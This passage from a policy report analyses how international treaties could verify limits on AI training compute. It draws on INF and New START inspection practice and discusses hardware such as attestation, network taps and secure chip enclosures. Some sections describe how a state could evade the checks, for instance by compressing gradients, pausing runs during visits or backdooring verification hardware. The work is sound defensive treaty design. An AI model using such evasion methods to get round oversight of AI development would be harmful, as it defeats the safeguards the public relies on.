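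The leading state's complaint is therefore strongest when the compute threshold is high, and negotiators could lower the threshold to address it. But the followers have the most reason to complain about a prohibition with a low threshold, so lowering it will make their problem worse unless the treaty also covers existing models and chips.

### How coverage shifts over time

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better algorithms undermine the second condition. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. To keep the same assurance, the limit of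 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years. This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

Greater efficiency especially helps developers behind the leaders stay below a compute threshold. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one recent year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, combined, so those two have a strong reason to economize. DeepSeek estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails the best American models by three to six months on reasoning, yet its pre-training used less compute than any threshold now in law. The same can happen within the United States. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that the American model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers chose their training data carefully.

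Distillation is another way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability with much less compute. If a treaty counts only the student's training run, a state could use a rival's public AI service as the teacher and stay far below the threshold. A state could also distill its own models, as the DeepSeek-V4 team did when it trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into one model. Negotiators would have to decide whether the specialists' compute counts toward the total. Counting a foreign teacher's compute would be harder, since the student's developer may not know the figure and has an incentive to deny using that teacher.

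Inference-time compute benefits whoever has the most chips. A finished model often gives a better answer if it generates a long chain of reasoning first. An answer of 100,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute as one of 1,000, and none of this adds to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the threshold laws and found none that attaches a duty to inference. A leading state could therefore stop at an agreed training limit and still get more out of its models than a rival with fewer chips.

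Even the leader's training runs do not grow steadily. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had for GPT-4.5, because it could get more improvement from reasoning and post-training. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the better model.

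Distributed training undermines the first condition because developers could split a large run among clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, limiting their memory, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run produces. It also warns that lower limits make tracking more intrusive and that a capable state could disguise the traffic.

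### Other ways to draw the line

Lowering the threshold covers more countries and leaves more margin for improvements in algorithms, but it also makes violations easier to hide because smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing rule-breaking on monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds fall. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Under the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s can perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is three times the European threshold and 30 times the MIRI limit. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce either limit. Inspectors would need sales records, informants and domestic police, whose quality varies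 by country, so a low limit could bind open societies more tightly than closed ones.

A treaty could instead cover chips regardless of their use. It would then apply to inference as well as training, and a large data center would remain covered despite distillation or better algorithms. At the MIRI limit of 16 H100s, the treaty would cover universities and small companies in dozens of countries, though most inspections would still take place in the United States, where most of the chips are. A fixed limit would also cover more sites each year, since the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

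Capability tests would measure the danger more directly, and a rule based on them would cover any efficient or distilled model that performed well enough. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits of this kind but reject them for now because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Tests can support a rule about releasing finished models, but they are much less useful for a ban on creating them, because by the time the results come in, the weights exist and someone may have copied them. A threshold set at the best performance available would have covered only American models since 2023, while one set at the best performance from about a year earlier would usually have included Chinese models too.

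The threshold could also move with the frontier. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that more than 200 notable models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, so a regulator that kept the threshold fixed would soon have many to supervise. Setting it at one-tenth of the largest known run would keep the group small. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and every model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with an estimate at or above that level is American. A moving threshold would therefore make the leader's complaint nearly permanent. The parties would also need to know the size of the leader's largest run, which companies often keep secret. Keeping the list short would mean raising the threshold fivefold a year, but for safety it should fall by two-thirds a year to cover the same abilities as algorithms improve.

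Of these options, coverage by chips holds up best against changes in how developers train and use models. It could be combined with a training limit, as in the MIRI draft, so that inspectors cover all large clusters but forbid only certain runs on them. The workload would still be unequal, but a state could not escape inspection by training its models more cleverly.

### Whether stricter checks follow greater danger

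All tiered thresholds assume that states will accept closer checks on more dangerous activities. A group at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament looked for this pattern in past treaties during a two-day research event in April 2026. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues), scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six variables: the number of verification methods, how deeply inspectors can look, whether inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections begin automatically, whether the treaty provides for states to use their own satellites and other remote sensing, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of methods and the depth of access count most.

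Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although an engineered disease could kill millions. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk treaties. The highest scores went to two American–Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), followed by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (53.74).

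Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, while agreements among many states had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran does not fit this explanation well, because it came fourth, at 48.82, although only Iran had to accept its inspections. The study is also small, and Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and do not estimate how easily a 14-point gap could arise by chance. It supports a modest link between danger and scrutiny, with politics often mattering more.

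Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events more readily than deep access to AI models and training data. If they are right about symmetry, the distribution of large models affects states' willingness to accept strict inspections, as well as fairness. American and Soviet inspectors had similar arsenals to examine, but a threshold that covers one country's developers and almost no one else's would give that country little to inspect in return, and so little reason to agree.

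## Reciprocal inspection of data centers

Washington and Moscow spent decades working out how to inspect each other's nuclear forces. Two of their treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010, gave both sides identical rights to visit the other's bases. Neither treaty is still in force, but negotiators can use their rules and records as a starting point for inspecting AI data centers.

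### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), required each side to declare the number and location of its missiles and launchers and update the figures every six months. The United States declared 846 missiles at 31 sites and the Soviet Union 1,846 missiles at 130 sites, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

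Inspectors checked these declarations during baseline visits in July and August 1988. According to the FAS history, American inspectors made 114 visits covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet inspectors made 31 visits.

After that, each side could make up to 185 short-notice visits: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reports that the host had 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but learned which site the team wanted to see only after it had landed, and then had nine hours to get it there. Inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared, including ones that had since closed, so they could not demand entry to an undeclared building because it looked suspicious.

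The treaty's inspection protocol, also on the FAS website, limited what inspectors could see. A team could have at most ten members and stay for 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed. It could watch the exits and search any vehicle that could carry a banned item. It could look inside any building or container big enough to hold such an item, but could examine smaller ones only from outside. If the team wanted a photograph, the host took it with the inspectors' instant camera and each side kept a print. At former missile bases, the host had to show that any covered object as large as a banned missile was something else, for example by weighing it or lifting part of the cover.

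Two factories had foreign inspectors permanently at the gate. Up to 30 Americans monitored the missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. They kept watch around the clock and could weigh and measure every vehicle that left. At Votkinsk, the Americans could also take images of sealed missile canisters and look inside them eight times a year. Both sides had equal rights, but the inspections burdened the Soviets more because Votkinsk still assembled missiles, while Magna had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II.

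The Soviet Union also planned to convert some bases for the banned SS-20 missile into bases for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. American negotiators feared that SS-20s could stay there, hidden in SS-25 canisters. An SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 had one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could detect from outside the canister. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases to create reference readings. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister, and if a reading differed from the SS-25 reference by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings. The measurements let them confirm that a missile was permitted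 without examining its warhead. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, notes that this was the treaty's only verification measure that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

By the time inspections ended in May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Much of the gap of 311 must come from visits outside the quotas, since both sides had the same quota of 185 but the Soviet Union had more sites to check and more missiles to destroy. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a banned Russian cruise missile. Washington had raised the matter with Moscow as early as 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the right to inspect had ended 12 years earlier.

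### New START

New START came into force in February 2011 and limited U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side handed over data twice a year, notified the other of changes in between, and gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. Each could also make 18 inspections a year, which the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides into ten Type One inspections, at sites with both deployed and non-deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones.

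On a Type One visit, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They also reused the INF neutron detectors, this time to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, as Sandia Lab News reported. The visits mattered because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside. After inspections stopped, the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) predicted that each side would remain fairly confident about the other's missiles and bombers but lose confidence about warheads over time. Satellites have a similar limitation with data centers.

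By February 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications. All the inspections took place before March 2020, when the two governments agreed to pause visits because of COVID-19. Until then, inspections averaged about 36 a year, so each side used almost its whole quota.

The visits never resumed, and in January 2023 the State Department said that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023). Russia suspended the treaty in February and had stopped sending notifications by March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. In response, the United States stopped taking part in verification. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a shared limit on these weapons for the first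 time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Reciprocity let each side retaliate, but it did not keep the inspections going. The parties to an AI agreement would have less time to restore inspections, because a state could complete a forbidden training run within 90 days of turning inspectors away.

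### From missile bases to data centers

Most steps in these treaties have a counterpart at a data center.

| Step | Under the missile treaties | At a data center | What the host could shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Sites and weapons, with updates every six months | Sites, chip types, serial numbers and power supply | Customers' names, purpose of each job |
| Baseline count | Visits to declared sites soon after the treaty begins | Count of servers and random check of serial numbers | Screens, code, model weights, training data |
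| Control of entrances | Inspectors at exits, permanent monitors at two factories | Watch on loading docks for chips going in or out | Shipments without covered chips, after a check |
| Short-notice visits | 10 to 20 a year | Another count in halls that inspectors choose on arrival, plus a look at cables and power | The same as in the baseline count |
| Challenge visits | None at undeclared sites | Visit to a building that may hold undeclared chips | Everything except proof that it holds no covered cluster |

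An AI agreement would probably need the challenge visits that the missile treaties left out. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and New START, had no known major failures. An earlier International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite those inspections.

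East and West had accepted limited challenge inspections before the INF Treaty. The Stockholm Document of 1986 let small teams of foreign officers inspect large military exercises, and the host could not refuse. Governments carried out five of these inspections in 1987, according to *On-Site Inspections Under The INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993). The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and allowed members to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

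That convention also introduced the term managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield anything unrelated to compliance. A visit to a data center might go as follows. Before the inspectors arrive, staff lock every screen and cover any labels that name customers. The inspectors hand in their phones, and the host examines their equipment to make sure it has no use beyond the inspection, as the INF protocol allowed. The inspectors then pick servers at random from a floor plan. The host's technician opens each one, and an inspector compares the chips' serial numbers with the declaration. The inspectors look at power lines and the cables between racks, but never touch a keyboard. They would still learn how the hall is laid out, cooled and cabled.

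The INF rule on size is harder to copy. INF inspectors could skip any space too small for a missile, but the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored fit into two standard servers, and almost any storeroom with enough power could hold a few more than that. If the threshold were higher, power supply might replace size as the test. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about a megawatt, so the host could exclude a room from inspection by showing that its power supply was too small.

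Inspectors would not have to read every serial number. Suppose a hall should contain 32,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and the operator has secretly moved 1 percent of them elsewhere. The chance that n random checks all miss the gap is about 0.99ⁿ, so 300 checks find it with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

At five minutes a check, five pairs of inspectors would finish in five hours. But in 90 days even these 320 missing chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a whole training run. To have the same chance of noticing 16 missing chips, the team would need to check nearly 5,500 chips and work for almost four days without a break.

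### Physical access in place of new technology

Chips that securely reported their own location and activity would make many of these visits unnecessary, but no one has shown that current chips could withstand tampering by a state that possesses them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments would not have to wait for better chips, because physical access can often substitute for immature technology. They assume that the major powers badly want an agreement and that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

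In their low-technology version, countries register their AI chips and inspectors confirm a random sample. Countries then use cameras and jointly monitored entrances to check that the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the registry and sample checks would take less than a year to set up and the monitored entrances less than two. The hard part would be finding the millions of chips that companies have already bought. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors at the gates of those factories would be the closest equivalent to the American inspectors at Votkinsk.

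Scher and Thiergart also propose a physical way to limit what chips can compute. In a typical large training run, groups of chips work on different data and repeatedly share gradients, the corrections each group calculates for the model's weights. An operator could divide the chips into pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and only a slow connection to the outside. A pod could still send text to users but could not share gradients fast enough for such a training run. Inspectors would not need to read any code. They would check the network equipment and leave cameras to detect any changes to it.

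Suppose the outside connection carries 100 megabits per second. One set of gradients for a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes and would need 4.4 hours to pass through, whereas ordinary training might require an exchange every 12 seconds. Sending users 1,000 tokens per second from each chip would take only about 4 megabits per second.

A determined developer could get around this limit by compressing the gradients to a quarter of their size and sharing them only once every 500 steps. Each exchange would then take 1.1 hours, and the next would not be due for 1.7 hours. To prevent this, negotiators would have to make the connection much slower. A pod could also perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days on its own, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that changes in training methods could defeat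 the limit, and that a strict limit might prevent permitted uses involving images or video.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more cautious about inspections. They think visits could establish how large a data center is, but inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. The two studies agree that access works well for locating and counting chips. Scher and Thiergart's alternative to logs for checking how operators use the chips is to restrict the hardware, but this also affects permitted work. Relying on access is also politically harder, because inspectors have to see more of the site to make up for missing technology.

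### What a quota of visits can find

Suppose a state has 100 declared data centers and a forbidden training run is under way at one of them. The other side makes 18 visits a year, as under New START, and chooses the sites at random without repeating any. It has an 18 percent chance of visiting the right one. If three sites are in violation, the chance of missing them all is

(82/100) × (81/99) × (80/98) ≈ 0.55

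so the inspectors reach at least one of the three with a probability of 45 percent.

These figures assume that the violation lasts all year and that any visit to the site reveals it. A missile may stay at its base for years, but a 90-day run would overlap with only four or five of the 18 visits. The chance of reaching a single violating site during the run would be about 4 percent. To do better, inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips did before the visit.

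They could also use intelligence to choose which sites to visit. If satellite images and informants suggested an 80 percent chance that the violation was at one of 20 particular sites, 18 visits to those sites would have a 72 percent chance of reaching it. But the state with better intelligence would benefit more from the same quota.

Equal quotas give unequal assurance when one state has more sites. With 18 visits each, inspectors would see 6 percent of the data centers in a state with 300 and 30 percent in a state with 60. Under the early INF quotas, 20 visits could cover 15 percent of the original Soviet sites but 65 percent of the American ones. The baseline visits reduced the problem by covering nearly all the sites on both sides.

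Fewer visits can give better coverage if there are also fewer sites. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, New START allowed 18 visits a year for 35 Russian sites, whereas its predecessor, START I, allowed 28 for 70 sites in Russia and three other former Soviet republics. Annual visits per site rose from 0.4 to 0.51. The center says coverage almost doubled, because each Type One visit collected information that had previously taken two visits.

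Negotiators could divide the visits in proportion to each state's number of sites. In the example with 300 and 60 data centers, the larger state would host 30 of the 36 visits and the smaller state six, so inspectors would see 10 percent of the sites in each. To see 30 percent in both, they would need 90 visits to the larger state. Either arrangement would tempt governments to declare a group of buildings as one site. A quota based on declared compute would avoid this, but about seven times as many inspectors would currently go to the United States as to China.

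### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that nuclear verification transfers easily to AI. Experts can check a neutron count against an agreed standard, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty about how AI systems behave, but less so for a limit on compute, because inspectors can measure chips, cables and power supplies.

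Even so, inspectors who found an SS-25 in its canister knew which missile it was, whereas a data center operator with nine hours' warning of a visit could stop a forbidden training run in seconds and load a permitted job.

Large runs are harder to conceal in this way because they occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The operator would have to interrupt the run whenever inspectors came and invent a believable history for all those chips. It could not easily rewire a whole hall before they arrived, so limits on cables would still help. These obstacles are small for a run on 320 chips, so occasional visits would not be enough and the parties would need devices that monitor continuously.

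Another difference, which Fujimoto and Benz note, is that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Inspectors would therefore need access to the property of companies that had not signed the treaty. Nuclear inspectors already deal with this, because the IAEA's rules cover civilian nuclear power as well as government facilities. Each government would have to pass a law requiring data center owners to admit foreign inspectors.

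The INF Treaty also offers a model for inspecting data centers abroad. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit American missile sites on their territory. The United States could seek similar agreements with countries that host American-owned data centers.

Many data centers serve hundreds of customers, and an inspection of one hall could expose information about companies uninvolved in AI training. Operators could keep the large AI clusters in separate halls with their own entrances. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into fewer facilities without changing who owns the chips, which would also reduce the number of inspections. However, some clusters are used for military work, and exempting them would give a state somewhere to hide a forbidden training run.

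Baker thinks states could reduce most of these difficulties to a level they have already managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data center. But Baker's argument depends on preparation, including secure ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. Inspectors would then mainly confirm that the chips' monitoring mechanisms are present and intact. Baker also finds that governments currently give AI security a fairly low priority, so they may not accept the burdens they accepted in nuclear arms control. The strongest nuclear verification systems have a good record, but undiscovered violations would not appear in it.

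The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. American and Soviet inspectors started with intermediate-range missiles before moving to the more important long-range ones. A first AI agreement could cover a few data centers that each side volunteered, and use them to test whether managed access worked. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise calls for more testing and for research that both countries can trust. Each government could also rehearse alone, as the Pentagon did in 1988 when it staged mock Soviet inspections at its own bases. An American team playing the Chinese inspectors could visit an American data center, count the chips and write down everything else it had learned.

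## Verification hardware on and around AI chips

A monitoring machine in a data center can record what AI chips do between inspections. But the foreign government that relies on those records fears that the host has tampered with the machine, and the host fears that it sends that government more than the agreed records. Cryptography removes some of these fears. The rest depend on who builds the machine, who can take it apart and where it sits.

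### How a machine makes a record that a rival can believe

Most designs combine four techniques that already protect phones and web traffic.

A digital signature shows which device produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. A power meter, for example, holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and its maker publishes a matching public key. The meter uses the private key to compute a short code for each reading. Anyone with the public key can check that the code fits the reading, but cannot make a valid code for a different one. If the operator changes "12 megawatts" to "9 megawatts", the check fails. But the check will not detect a cable run around the meter, because the meter will then measure too little power and sign that reading as usual.

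A cryptographic commitment lets a prover keep data secret and later show that it has not been changed. The prover adds a long random number to the data and runs both through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any input into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the input changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The prover gives the verifier only the fingerprint. If the verifier later asks about the data, the prover reveals it and the random number, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check that the fingerprints match. The random number prevents the verifier from working out the data early by hashing likely entries, such as "training" and "inference", and comparing the results. Each fingerprint can also cover the one before it, so that the prover cannot later delete or insert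 a record without detection.

Secure boot controls which software a chip will start. The manufacturer stores a public key permanently in the chip. When the chip powers on, a small program that nobody can alter uses this key to check the signature on the next program, and starts it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that runs AI jobs. Whoever holds the signing key can approve new software at any time, so secure boot can be neutral only if the keyholder is neutral.

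Remote attestation tells someone outside the building which software the chip has started:

1. As the chip starts up, it hashes each program and stores the fingerprints where later programs cannot change them.
2. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks the manufacturer's certificate for that key, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

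The random number stops the operator from replaying an old answer. But the procedure fails if the private key leaks, because any computer with the key could then give the right answers. An operator might extract the key in a laboratory, or a manufacturer might keep a copy and share it with its government. China would have reason to worry about this if it relied on American chips for evidence about an American data center.

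Attestation also underlies confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that the machine's operator cannot read. According to an article in Lawfare, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, and it is probably good enough to begin verification. But industry developed it for commercial customers, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protecting against physical attacks by states and protecting the chip owner's private data as open problems.

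### What the devices record

Four kinds of device could apply these techniques in a data center.

| Device | What goes in | What comes out | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload log on the chip | Code, models and data that the chip loads | Signed fingerprints and operation counts | Whether a declared job ran on that chip | What chips without a log did |
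| Power meter or other physical sensor | Electric current or another physical signal | Signed readings | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Which job they worked on |
| Network tap | Traffic on a cable | Fingerprints with times | What data crossed the cable, once the prover produces it | What happened without crossing the cable |
| Location check | A timed challenge | A signed reply | That the chip is within a certain distance | Who is using the chip, and for what |

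Workload logs give the most detailed evidence. Before running a job, the operator declares its code, its model and the chips it will use. The chips then log fingerprints of what they load, and an auditor compares the log with the declaration. Someone still has to work out what the code does, and a developer could write training code that looks like inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, lists checking deliberately obscured code as an unsolved problem.

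Physical sensors help find work that the operator never declared. In the method that Baker and colleagues describe, auditors rerun parts of declared jobs to confirm how much compute they used. They then add up all the declared jobs and compare the sum with the total estimated from the sensors. A hall of 32,000 advanced chips can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the estimate can be off by 10 percent, a hidden job of 10²⁵ FLOP could go undetected. That equals the European threshold and is ten times the MIRI draft's limit. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that hall, the estimate would have to be accurate to within 1 percent. Random errors partly cancel out over 90 days, but an operator could exploit a consistent error.

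Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal covers more than about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without moving the chip's private key. Early prototypes are accurate to a few hundred miles, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. That can show that a chip has probably left a country, except near a border, but not that it is still in its declared building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its user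 and its use, and timing a reply checks only location.

### Fingerprinting the traffic of a whole data center

Network taps have the most detailed published design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that handles all the traffic between a data center's chips and the outside world. It works as follows:

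1. Inspectors confirm that every cable out of the cluster passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and evens out the timing of packets, which could carry one too.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier, over an optical fiber.
4. A splitter on that fiber, a passive optical part with no processor, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can then check that the fingerprints are right and that nothing else is leaving.
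5. The prover stores the original data. When the verifier later picks a fingerprint to check, the prover sends the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the computation.

Overwriting the packets creates a problem with the unpredictable numbers that internet connections need. An attacker who could guess these numbers might hijack the connection, but whichever side chose them could use them to smuggle out a message. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin flip in which each side's own device commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

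The prover also has to keep a lot of data. A chatbot usually sends its answer one token at a time, and each token carries about 200 bytes of packaging. A service that sends a billion 1,000-token answers a day would produce about 200 terabytes daily, or 18 petabytes in 90 days. That would fill 600 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which a company running such a service could afford.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of a forbidden training run from leaving the building undetected, but it cannot prevent the run itself. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, and the operator would have to disguise all of it as answers that still matched when the secure facility reran them. Someone could also carry the weights out on a drive, so the design needs guards at the doors. It assumes that the data center serves a finished model to customers, and it does not limit messages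 hidden in what those customers send in. Cankaya and colleagues are planning further taps on the cables between chips to record the numbers that chips exchange during training. This would give more direct evidence of a covert run.

They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. This does not cover the physical monitoring of the building, or the facility that reruns the jobs.

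### On the chip or beside it

Harack and colleagues favor narrow-purpose devices installed in data centers over functions built into AI chips, partly because the devices are faster to deploy. A meter or a tap can go next to chips that are already running. A new security feature built into chips takes years to design, manufacture and bring into wide use as new chips replace old ones, and until then a state could do its forbidden training on older hardware.

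Their other reason is that nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip after manufacture. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a harmful change to a few of them could leak a key or falsify a log. Cankaya and colleagues give examples of how an attacker might do this. A supplier could hide the change in a circuit block that it sells to the chip's designer. A factory could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or someone could swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging. No software update can repair these changes once the chip is in use. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the known countermeasures and found that none gives enough protection on its own.

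A single-purpose device can be far simpler. It might contain only a sensor, a small processor and a signing key, with circuits built from older, larger transistors that a laboratory can examine under a microscope. This simplicity limits what it can measure. Baker and colleagues expect that features inside chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error. They warn that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip, which reduces the advantage in speed. A regime could start with external devices and add chip features later, if both sides found a way to check them.

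One well-known proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a more powerful device next to the chip. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a secure processor that monitors the information going to and from an AI chip and blocks computations that break the agreed rules. It could, for instance, stop a training run that passed a compute limit or continued without a required safety test. A tamper-resistant enclosure would disable the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. The processor would check compliance on site, so the chip would not have to send details of its work to anyone. An agreed number of authorized parties could update the rules together, and the design would be public so that every state could study it.

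Ammann, who helped to propose the design, believes it is technically feasible and points out that secure enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for more than 20 years. But those processors are small, and an AI chip needs heavy power, cooling and fast connections through the casing. Publishing the design shows what the device should do, but each state must still find out whether the factory built it that way. Because a FlexHEG can block computations, a compromised one could shut down a country's AI services, which is more serious than a wrong reading from a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules.

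### Six layers of evidence

No single device covers every way of cheating, so Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Verifiers must confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared computation, that they have the required properties, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

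| Layer | Main strength | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | Some versions are common, but secure designs need more work and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Some versions fit existing chips | Suitable taps and methods for analyzing their data need development |
| Physical sensors | Fit existing chips | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and checking methods need development |
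| Whistleblower programs | Simple, with precedents | Could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Could start soon, but may fail against people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Needs no help from the other state | Already in use, but other countries find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they expect states to be able to get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. They think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Their analysis covers only large-scale use (thousands of chips running for several months), so it excludes a run on 320 chips, which is enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit in 90 days.

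Several layers are useful because a cheater has to defeat all of them. If three layers each have a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. That figure is too low if the layers share a weakness. Taps, sensors and chips from one supplier might all contain the same backdoor, and then the chance of missing a violation would be much closer to 30 percent.

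The verification methods that will be ready first, such as whistleblowing and interviews, are also the ones that work least equally across countries. An engineer in the United States who suspects a violation can go to a journalist, a lawyer or a member of Congress. An engineer in China would take a much greater risk by reporting one, and the problem is serious enough that Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. A regime that began with these methods would probably give Beijing more confidence in American compliance than it gave Washington in Chinese compliance. Verification devices will take longer to develop, but a device such as a power meter works the same way in both countries.

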